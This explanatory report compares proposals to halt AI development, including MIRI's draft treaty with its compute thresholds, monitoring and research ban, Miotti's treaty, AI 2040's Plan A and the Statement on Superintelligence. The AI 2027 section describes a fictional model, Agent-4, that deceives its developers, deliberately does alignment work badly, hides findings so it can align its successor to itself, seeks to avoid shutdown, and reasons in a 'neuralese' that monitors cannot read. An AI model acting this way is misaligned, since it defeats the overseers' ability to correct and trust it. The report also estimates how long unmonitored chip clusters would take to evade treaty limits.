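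The largest unmonitored cluster, with 16 chips, could reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold for needing permission in about a week, but would need two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP ban on new models. That is slow enough to deter most people. The protection is weaker for existing models, because the ban on modifying them starts at 10^23 FLOP, which the same 16 chips would reach in 73 days. Somebody could download a strong open model and illegally modify it for ten weeks without being monitored. Scher and colleagues give times only for 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but modifying an existing model looks like the more practical way to cheat.

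In August Scher had described a limit of eight H100s, which would double all these times. The November draft allows 16 but mentions that the limit might have to go back to eight. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. The drafters think that finding 100,000 chips in one place is easy and finding 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. Chips working together on one job would count as one cluster wherever they were, so splitting a cluster between ten apartments would still break the rule, but it would be harder for an inspector to notice.

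To allow verification, countries would have 120 days to locate their clusters, put them in declared facilities and submit a register, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Monitors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly. If they could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few factories make them. A country that suspected a secret site in another could ask for a challenge inspection. If the whole Executive Council consented, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb the hardware.

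### Why a compute cap needs a research ban

If the agreement capped compute but did not restrict research, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could supply that in nine days. To keep the original protection, inspectors would have to cut the cluster limit threefold each year too, from 16 chips to five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. They would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

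The MIRI researchers worry more about a sudden advance than about a steady trend, which would give warning. For example, a method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference might undermine the agreement before anyone had time to lower the limits. A kind of AI unlike today's neural networks might not need many chips at all.

Their answer is Article VIII, which restricts research in four areas:

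- training methods that would significantly move general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train a model outside monitored facilities, for instance across many scattered chips, or to evade the thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

More efficient chips are on the list partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. A division of the Technical Body would classify research in these areas as either "Controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "Banned", which countries could not fund, teach, publish or host. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

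The ban would be hard to verify, which Scher called one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to building the strongest models. The United States and China would interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that might cheat. Scher described the list of methods as a kitchen-sink approach. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might not.

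Domestic law could also be an obstacle. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. As Scher acknowledged, it is still unclear whether the Constitution allows this kind of secrecy.

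### Which alignment research could continue

Article VIII doesn't mention alignment research, so such research is restricted only if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Some alignment work would clearly be allowed, such as testing existing models for dishonesty, trying to read their internal workings and studying how to supervise a model that might be working against its supervisors. Methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as new ways of prompting it, also fall outside the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models.

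The ban might catch alignment researchers who work on training, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better often makes it more useful as well. For example, some of the people who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback wanted to align AI with human wishes, and it became a standard step in turning a base model into a commercial chatbot. If the agreement had existed then, the officials classifying research could reasonably have called it both a safety method and a large increase in capability. The word "significantly" in Article VIII gives them some room, but a cautious official would probably count borderline work as at least Controlled.

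The whitelist causes a separate problem. Suppose a researcher invents a way to train a model not to deceive its users. If officials don't classify the method as restricted, she could try it on any downloadable model without permission, as long as she used less than 10^22 FLOP. That is about 0.3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and enough for many fine-tuning experiments. To find out whether the method still works at a larger scale, she would first need the Technical Body to whitelist it, and the body would have only her small experiments to judge by. Until the method was whitelisted, inspectors would treat an unfamiliar technique in a monitored run as evidence of illegal research.

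Without an exception, a researcher could not train a model stronger than today's to test whether her method still works on more capable models. Article IV lets the Technical Body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if its director considers them safe. An exception may permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or give medium-sized runs a presumption of approval.

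Most evaluations need no exception, since testing a finished model is inference. The exception helps with evaluations that involve training. For example, an evaluator might retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, to learn how much harm it could do if misused. For a large model, a thorough attempt might exceed 10^23 FLOP. Read generously, the exception could also cover a larger model trained only for alignment research, but the text mentions only evaluations, and the United States or China could veto any exception. It also relaxes only the limits on training runs, so researchers still couldn't use banned methods. And the director would have to judge a new, more capable model safe before anyone had trained it, which is close to the circularity in PauseAI's proposal.

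The draft allows inference on old models, so alignment researchers could get help from any model that existed when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues give "extant versions of" ChatGPT as an example. The best assistant available would therefore depend on the date the agreement came into force, and it could be much stronger than anything a developer could legally train afterwards. The agreement might restrict work to make these assistants cheaper or better, though, because the drafters write in their notes on Article VIII that the ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used for inference as well as training.

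### What would end the halt

The treaty articles set no condition for lifting the halt, and Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Conditions appear only in the surrounding report, as suggestions whose details are open to debate. Scher and colleagues suggest an alignment field with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and a globally monitored project that would resume development cautiously. They add that world leaders may also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power first.

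They expect this to take a long time, "potentially decades". A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, they write, but might not be enough. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with the other problems. They call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI to do the alignment research so that a short pause would be enough. Leaders who planned for a long halt could still end it early if they came to think a shorter one was acceptable.

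The draft makes it easier to tighten the limits than to relax them. If delay would be a security risk, the director of the Technical Body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, or longer if the Executive Council approved. Raising the threshold permanently would require the agreement of both the United States and China. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters in the process.

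The position of the line makes the first suggested condition hard to assess. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, where people might not survive a mistake. If so, years of success with models below 10^24 FLOP, or with whatever models existed at signing, would be little evidence that researchers could solve those problems. The record would be more convincing if researchers had learned why their methods work and could predict where they would fail. That may be what the drafters mean by a consensus on methods, and the monitored project could then test the predictions on slightly stronger systems. But the drafters don't describe what evidence would justify the project's first step above the line.

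MIRI also concedes that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. If leaders came to believe that somebody was building superintelligence in secret, they might have to either tolerate that risk or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### The same number in two other treaties

Two years before MIRI's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a moratorium at the same 10^24 FLOP, with regulation of everything above 10^21 FLOP. Miotti's treaty goes further than MIRI's on existing models, because it would prohibit possessing and using systems above the line as well as developing them. Read literally, it would require people to stop using GPT-4. Unlike MIRI's draft, it has no research ban. Countries would instead meet at least once a year and could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. This is simpler to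 negotiate, but the limit would have to keep falling, eventually to a level that people could reach with computers nobody can monitor.

Miotti's proposal also differs in how the moratorium would end. Countries would set up an international agency to study powerful AI and learn how to control it. The agency could end the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Unlike MIRI's articles, this proposal makes a specific body responsible for safety research, but the same body would build the system and judge whether it is safe.

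The other treaty, closely related to MIRI's, is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article IV* sets the same three compute thresholds as MIRI's November draft but makes permission for a medium-sized run easier to get. The developer can go ahead if the international agency doesn't answer within 30 days or ask for more time, and there is no whitelist. Exceptions such as the one for safety evaluations need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council.

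The research ban is wider in the book's version. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* bans any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise a model's capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also bans all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. An alignment technique that made a model slightly more capable would be banned under that wording, but might be allowed under the November draft because of the word "significantly". The November draft therefore loosened the research ban for alignment researchers, though it also added obstacles to testing their ideas at scale.

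### Revisions in 2026

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still presents the November agreement, and the conference version that Scher and colleagues published on 15 July 2026 keeps the thresholds of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, the suggested lifting conditions and the phrase "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues now describe the draft as what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. Their examples of near-frontier models "of today" are still DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025.

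MIRI's own researchers have raised doubts about two of the draft's assumptions. In a December 2025 post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team estimated that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall 60-fold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the hundredfold margin between 10^24 FLOP and the largest runs of 2025 would last a little over one year instead of four. In April 2026, the team published a post on whether covert training across scattered chips could undermine international restrictions.

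## At what point does the AI 2027 slowdown scenario stop, and what does it do next?

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* stops at a model far beyond any that existed when the scenario came out in April 2025, whereas MIRI's draft sets its limit below models that developers had already trained. At that point in the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the compute for training Agent-4 at roughly 4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 40,000 times MIRI's limit. OpenBrain stops because its researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims other than the ones they tried to give it, and compute plays no part in the decision.

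### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain designs its models mainly to speed up AI research, so that each one helps build the next. It is racing American rivals and a Chinese company, DeepCent. The last column of the table shows the progress multiplier explained earlier, so 3× means the company makes three weeks' algorithmic progress in one week.

| Model | Date in the story | What it can do | Algorithmic progress |
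|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | early 2026 | solves well-specified coding problems very fast, but struggles with long tasks | 1.5×, later 2× |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but picks them only as well as a scientist in OpenBrain's bottom quarter | 3× |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | beats the best human programmers, and works faster and more cheaply | 4×, then 10× in June and 25× in August |
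| Agent-4 | September 2027 | a single copy beats any human at AI research | 50×, then 70× in October |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers, each working 30 times faster than a human. But algorithmic progress only quadruples, because extra programmers help less and less when experiments still have to wait for chips. Algorithms also account for only about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, which grows at its normal rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

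Kokotajlo and colleagues set the story in 2027 because that was the most likely year in their forecasts. Their median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the year-long progress from Agent-2 to superintelligence could plausibly go five times slower or faster.

The reasoning models of 2025 wrote out their intermediate steps in English, and researchers could read this "chain of thought" to see how a model had reached its answer. In the scenario, this changes in March 2027, when Agent-3 can instead pass long lists of numbers back to itself, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call "neuralese". A written word or word fragment carries about 17 bits of information, and one of these lists might carry over a thousand times as much. Agent-3 can reason for longer this way, but people can no longer follow its reasoning.

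OpenBrain is already relying on AI for alignment. In April 2027 it plans to align Agent-3 with existing methods, monitor it, and then have it work out how to align the next model. The first step only partly succeeds. Agent-3 isn't plotting against the company, but it has learned to produce whatever looks good to its supervisors, and it is reliably honest only where the training process can check its answers. Copies of Agent-3 then help supervise Agent-4's training, but they can't reliably tell good results from ones that merely look good. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at improving AI, because OpenBrain trained it on a lot of AI improvement work and hardly any alignment work.

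Agent-4 comes out of this process with its own aims, which are roughly to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It is also willing to deceive OpenBrain.

### What triggers the stop

In September 2027, tests suggest that Agent-4 is deliberately doing some of its alignment work badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. Both signs could have innocent explanations, and the tools are known to raise false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent model, even if it is weaker. Management hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind.

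In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. In the race ending, the company instead continues, and Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4.

The halt line in this scenario is evidence that a model has bad aims. Developers would not have to give up a model that gave no cause for alarm, but nothing can trigger the halt until somebody has built a model with bad aims and caught it. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught", since Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman, and they don't know how hard a real company would look. The people best placed to look also work for the company that would lose its lead by stopping. Even after they find something, four of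 the ten committee members vote to continue.

### From the vote to superintelligence

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to coordinate, so that they have to write to each other in English. The alignment team uses weaker models to read all the messages and look for lies, then trains a lie detector on what it finds.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. Before that, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, its inner circle had only about ten people with a year or more of experience in aligning superhuman AI, compared with 140 working on capabilities.

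The enlarged team questions older, isolated copies of Agent-4 about their research, and the copies contradict each other. The team concludes that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read a neural network's internal workings, and had hidden this so that it could align the next model to itself. This is the first evidence to satisfy OpenBrain's leaders, and the company shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

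The team next trains Safer-1, in October 2027. It starts from Agent-2's pre-training, removes the neuralese and makes the new model reason in English. The team also avoids rewarding the model for reasoning that looks good, since that would teach it to hide its real thoughts. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same as before, but people can generally read what it is thinking and would notice any serious plotting. It speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. According to the notes, Agent-4 helps train Safer-1 because humans could no longer keep up unassisted, so the return to a weaker model depends partly on one the company no longer trusts.

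OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and by December DeepCent has a model of similar ability. To make up for this, the President uses a wartime production law in November to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Diplomats also consider a deal with China, including a moratorium in which inspectors would check that both countries had switched off their chips. The two governments agree on nothing because neither wants to be seen to give in. No other country's development stops at any point.

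In January 2028 the team finishes Safer-2, which reasons in English like Safer-1 but performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October. It is aligned because a new training method instils the right goals instead of rewarding the appearance of them. Safer-3 follows in February, with an AI research progress multiplier of 200 and better performance than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Its design resembles Agent-4's, so humans can no longer read its reasoning, though Safer-2 can.

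Safer-3 then gives the President three strategies: hold back, race, or make a deal with China. It estimates that there is still some risk of losing control of its successors, and that more time would reduce this risk. The President chooses to race.

Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April 2028. Almost half a million superhuman AI researchers now work at 40 times human speed, and the human alignment researchers can't keep up. Some plead for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, and OpenBrain tells its AIs to continue.

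In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence about six months after the vote. In the race ending it gets there in December 2027, so slowing down delays superintelligence by roughly four months. OpenBrain never stops training models. For about three months it has a weaker model than the one it gave up, but even that model is nearly as useful for research as Agent-3 was in August, with a multiplier of 20 compared with 25. Of the proposals covered so far, this one leaves alignment researchers with by far the most powerful AI help.

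### Who does the alignment work

In the slowdown, AIs do "most of the intellectual labor (and all of the coding)". Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. Because nobody fully trusts the AIs, humans read and debate the experiment reports and the safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe to use.

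Under the plan that failed with Agent-3, the company could code and run experiments quickly, but it had about ten people to judge the results and could not rely on Agent-3 to tell real solutions from ones that only looked impressive. The slowdown adds hundreds of human judges by January and gives them better evidence, because they can read a model's thoughts as well as its answers.

Suppose the team wants Safer-1's successor to be honest. It trains a version on one set of exercises, then reads that version's reasoning in cases where lying would earn a higher score. If the version reasons that nobody will check, the exercises have failed, even if all its answers were honest. The team changes the exercises and tries again. With AIs running the experiments, it can repeat this many times in a couple of months, and the result is Safer-2.

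After that, humans can no longer check the models directly. They rely on Safer-2's assessment of Safer-3, which then helps to design Safer-4. By April, AIs have written most of the safety case and most of the tests for Safer-4, and the alignment team knows that if the model is misaligned, they will find out too late. The closest thing to a condition for ending the slowdown is a safety case that OpenBrain's own researchers find good enough while a rival is catching up. The Future of Life Institute had wanted outside experts to audit the safety protocols, and MIRI wanted a consensus on methods, backed by years of successful work.

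### How much luck the slowdown needs

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they then asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control if the story branched at the same point. They went through several versions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland recall that this ending was harder to write because they were steering a difficult situation towards a good outcome. The slowdown is therefore their best guess at how things could go well from there, and its success in the scenario is not evidence that a stop this late would usually work.

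AI 2027 does not recommend its slowdown ending. It says the committee was right to slow down, but it disagrees with many of the choices in both endings and says that the slowdown "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". In its summary, humanity muddles through on luck, rude awakenings, intense technical effort and "virtuous people winning power struggles". The ending was published partly as a challenge to others. AI 2027 says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it and invites both companies to spell out their own version. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that most of the people they have talked to at leading AI companies don't expect to have to slow down.

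Some readers who admired the scenario found only the race ending believable and thought the slowdown relied on a series of improbable successes. That's a fair complaint. Researchers have to catch a superhuman AI that is scheming against them and then find a training method that reliably instils good aims, which has been an open problem for years, all in about two months. Safer-2 must be able to detect bad aims in a smarter model whose thoughts no human can read. DeepCent must not overtake in the meantime, and nobody on the committee can use the AIs to seize power, though some members in the scenario are tempted. If any of these conditions fails, the ending could be as bad as the race ending.

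A model that reasons in readable English might also not be capable enough. The scenario needs neuralese to be so useful that OpenBrain adopts it in March 2027 despite the loss of oversight, yet a model without it matches Agent-4 by January 2028. Both can be true because researchers had made years' worth of algorithmic progress in between, and a readable model could use much of it. But DeepCent could use similar advances and keep its models unreadable, which ought to give it an advantage. OpenBrain stays competitive mainly because it has five times the compute.

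The length of the slowdown depends heavily on how much Safer-1 speeds up research. If it had made research 5 times faster instead of 20, and alignment work had slowed in proportion (a crude assumption), the three months from the vote to Safer-2 would have become a year. DeepCent was two months behind when the slowdown started.

Kokotajlo and colleagues partly anticipated this doubt. They knew of no leading company that used neuralese in 2025, and guessed that the gain was still too small to justify the less efficient training. They expected that to change by April 2027, but allowed that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the scenario would be more optimistic. The slowdown might also be unnecessary, because researchers could have read Agent-4's intentions from the start.

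### What the same group recommends

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published its actual recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote the final prose of *AI 2027*, calls the new scenario a wish list. Like *AI 2027*, it describes events step by step, but these are events the group wants to happen. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

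Plan A stops development twice, first soon after the two governments agree to a deal. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes each country declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world pausing new training runs, probably with inspectors verifying that chips are only running finished models. The halt line at this stage is whatever models exist when the pause begins. Alignment researchers could keep using those models as assistants, since inference continues.

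After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms, including their training and alignment methods, while data centres that serve customers stay private. The deal forbids the kind of runaway acceleration through automated AI research that drives *AI 2027*, and it lets companies in several countries reach similar capabilities so that no project gets far ahead. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since signing, for instance with kill switches.

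*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes the second stop as a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. The goal is then to hand control to AIs that people are fairly sure have their interests at heart, which the group guesses will happen in 2040. The reviewer thinks the group was careful not to claim that this handover would be wise.

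This second limit lies below the point where the slowdown in *AI 2027* runs into trouble. Safer-3 beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and is far ahead of them at AI research, and OpenBrain goes from there to superintelligence in two months. Plan A would hold AI at about the level of top human experts for some five years. During that time, AI could do much of the alignment work, as it does in the slowdown. Researchers would have years to check that work, and people outside the company could check it too because the methods would be published. Both plans depend on AI at this level being safe enough to use and good enough to help. But as long as the deal holds, Plan A doesn't depend on finishing the work before a rival catches up.

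### Why stop at ten years?

Plan A delays superintelligence by only ten years, and some critics want much more. One reason for the limit, according to the summary, is that a pause can't stop every covert project, so the longer it lasts, the greater the chance that somebody secretly builds superintelligence. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement thought the group expected the treaty to collapse eventually, which would explain why the plan slows AI only enough for alignment research to pull ahead.

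Another commenter objected to Plan A's openness. He argued that limits on big data centres won't be enough if researchers can publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and he wanted legal penalties for spreading such ideas. MIRI's draft is closer to his position because it forbids publishing research that it classifies as banned, while Plan A makes publication compulsory at the frontier. The reply in the thread was that Plan A does try hard to slow algorithmic progress, so that most gains come from adding compute, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases.

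The reply is reasonable, but it leaves Plan A exposed to a sudden discovery, which openness would spread everywhere. Secrecy is also risky, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the commenter wanted, both governments would know of an efficient algorithm and either could run it in secret.

The group also included a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one participant took to mean gaining more than 25 years. A member of the group replied that it was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The strictest versions would also dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. The worry is that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could then give its owner a decisive lead, because nearly all other chips would be gone. The same project would matter little under Plan A, where the declared data centres are enormous.

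## What would the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence prohibit?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", a kind of AI that nobody had yet built. The ban could end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The statement gives no number, test or date for recognising superintelligence.

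In a short preamble, the Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It says many leading companies aim to build such AI within a decade, and it lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. It distinguishes superintelligence from AI "tools", which it thinks may greatly improve health and prosperity.

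### Who signed

The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Prince Harry and Meghan, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also signed. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described the inclusion of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while the Trump White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Nate Soares of MIRI signed too, though Soares would have worded the statement differently.

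Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories on launch day, and the Future of Life Institute was soon advertising over 15,000. The institute's next monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In July 2026 the statement's site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. A month earlier, a list of open letters on the institute's main site had shown 134,015. The two figures conflict, and the lower one is safer to use because the statement's site explains where some of the signatures came from.

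### What the poll asked

The institute released the statement with a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents then chose how each should be developed, with options from "never" to "as quickly as possible".

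| How it should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| never | 17% | 30% |
| only once shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| positions in between | 22% | 16% |
| through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026 on the institute's site), reported that 64% want superintelligence to wait until scientists agree it is safe. That figure adds the first two rows, and nearly half of those people had chosen "never". Scientific consensus might not persuade them, which would make the statement's second condition hard to meet.

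Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who weren't sure and about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

The description may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, but also that supporters expect enormous benefits. Ignorance about AI doesn't fully explain the result, though, since 72% of the highest scorers on a quiz about what AI can already do chose "never" or "only once shown to be safe", compared with 49% of the lowest scorers.

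The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 69% of 1,004 likely voters polled in February 2026 wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. That doesn't show that support rose from 64%, because the February poll sampled a different population and had respondents choose between pairs of opposing statements.

### Two ways to read it

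The Statement on Superintelligence sets no compute threshold or capability test. It does not say who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, or who would decide which public must agree. "Development" could mean a training run or all the research leading up to one. The statement also has no rule for systems that fall just short of superintelligence.

Read literally, the prohibition would permit most AI-assisted alignment research, including kinds that nobody could do in 2025. A laboratory could build a system that matches the best human researchers and run thousands of copies on alignment problems, because the system would not significantly outperform all humans. Even a system that beat every human at AI research would be legal if it were mediocre at enough other things. Agent-4, the model that alarms OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, might well be legal on this reading.

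The press release makes the line less clear. In it, Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the preamble's definition requires it to "significantly" outperform them at "essentially all" such tasks. A system that was better than anyone at mathematics, law and programming but poor at managing a long project might meet Hardin's definition but not the preamble's.

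On a precautionary reading, the statement would also forbid work that could lead to superintelligence. The best argument for this reading is in the institute's own poll. If AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within weeks, a ban that applies only at the end would leave regulators almost no time to act, and by then the system itself might be doing the development. But this reading would cover a lot of work, including better training algorithms and AI that automates research. Alignment researchers would lose access to the strongest assistants, because those assistants could also be used to build their successors. MIRI's draft agreement is one way to implement this reading.

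The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, takes a middle position in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He would forbid any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. Under this rule, a laboratory could use a strong model to test whether another model lies, but probably could not let a strong model redesign its own training unsupervised. He added that most critics of the statement didn't expect superintelligence for years, and that if they were right, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

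### How its backers read it

Russell denied that the statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers think could cause human extinction. Hardin likewise wrote that the signatories wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education, and were not asking for AI development to slow down. Both descriptions fit the literal reading much better than the precautionary one.

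The signatories also disagreed about whether the ban should ever end. Bengio saw the conditions for lifting it as a way to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which he thought required AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people and a stronger say for the public. The actor Stephen Fry and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore seem to want a permanent ban. Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all, and Moore called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary.

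Tegmark acknowledged that people had signed for different reasons. By his account, Mullen saw losing control of AI as a national security threat, others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. Proof that a superintelligence was controllable might satisfy Mullen, but it would not address the objection that machines would do all the work. People with that objection would at least have a say under the second condition, which requires strong public buy-in.

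### Is it too vague to enforce?

Tegmark and Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the statement soon after its launch in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Shapira. Ball argued that a ban needs a law, that a law needs a definition, and that any definition of superintelligence would cover useful systems. He described an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, was a better lawyer and programmer than anyone, and sped up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous. He feared that in practice lawmakers would just pick a future model and ban it, for example by allowing GPT-6 but not GPT-7.

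Tegmark replied that the vagueness was deliberate. He had argued earlier that people demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that the statement was meant to create the same kind of political will. According to the preamble, it is also meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This matters because politicians and researchers may keep quiet if they think they are alone. Scott Alexander also defended stating a goal first and working out specific plans later. Kokotajlo said he had signed because the statement was basically common sense, and that much work remained to turn it into policy.

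This is a good answer to the complaint that the statement isn't a law, since nobody had claimed it was. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He has a point, because an inspector can check a child's age, but a regulator would have to judge whether an unfinished project would produce superintelligence.

Legislators have since begun drafting bans on superintelligence. In a September 2026 opinion piece, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wrote that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit it in Britain and make the country lead on an international ban. Miotti also wrote that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced similar legislation in the United States.

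Tegmark also argued that a law could work without the definition. A drug company must show independent experts that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms, and he wanted AI companies to do the same for their systems. They might have to show that a system won't help terrorists make biological weapons, or that it won't overthrow the government. He pointed out that before building a nuclear reactor, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

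Ball correctly noted that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban on superintelligence. Licensing would cover dangerous systems well short of superintelligence, and the experts would decide without any test of public support. Ball also doubted that licensing would work. Aviation regulators check engines and other parts against detailed standards, but no comparable standards exist for an AI system that can do almost anything. He expected groups that feared losing their jobs to use the regulator to block harmless systems. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

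### Can scientists agree without building it?

Ball also objected to the first lifting condition. He argued that speculation can't settle whether superintelligence is safe, so researchers would have to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. If the ban forbade that, he said, no consensus could form. If it made an exception for an approved group, that group would have a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. According to thezvi, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said never to build it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had taken the lifting conditions to be a concession to people like Ball.

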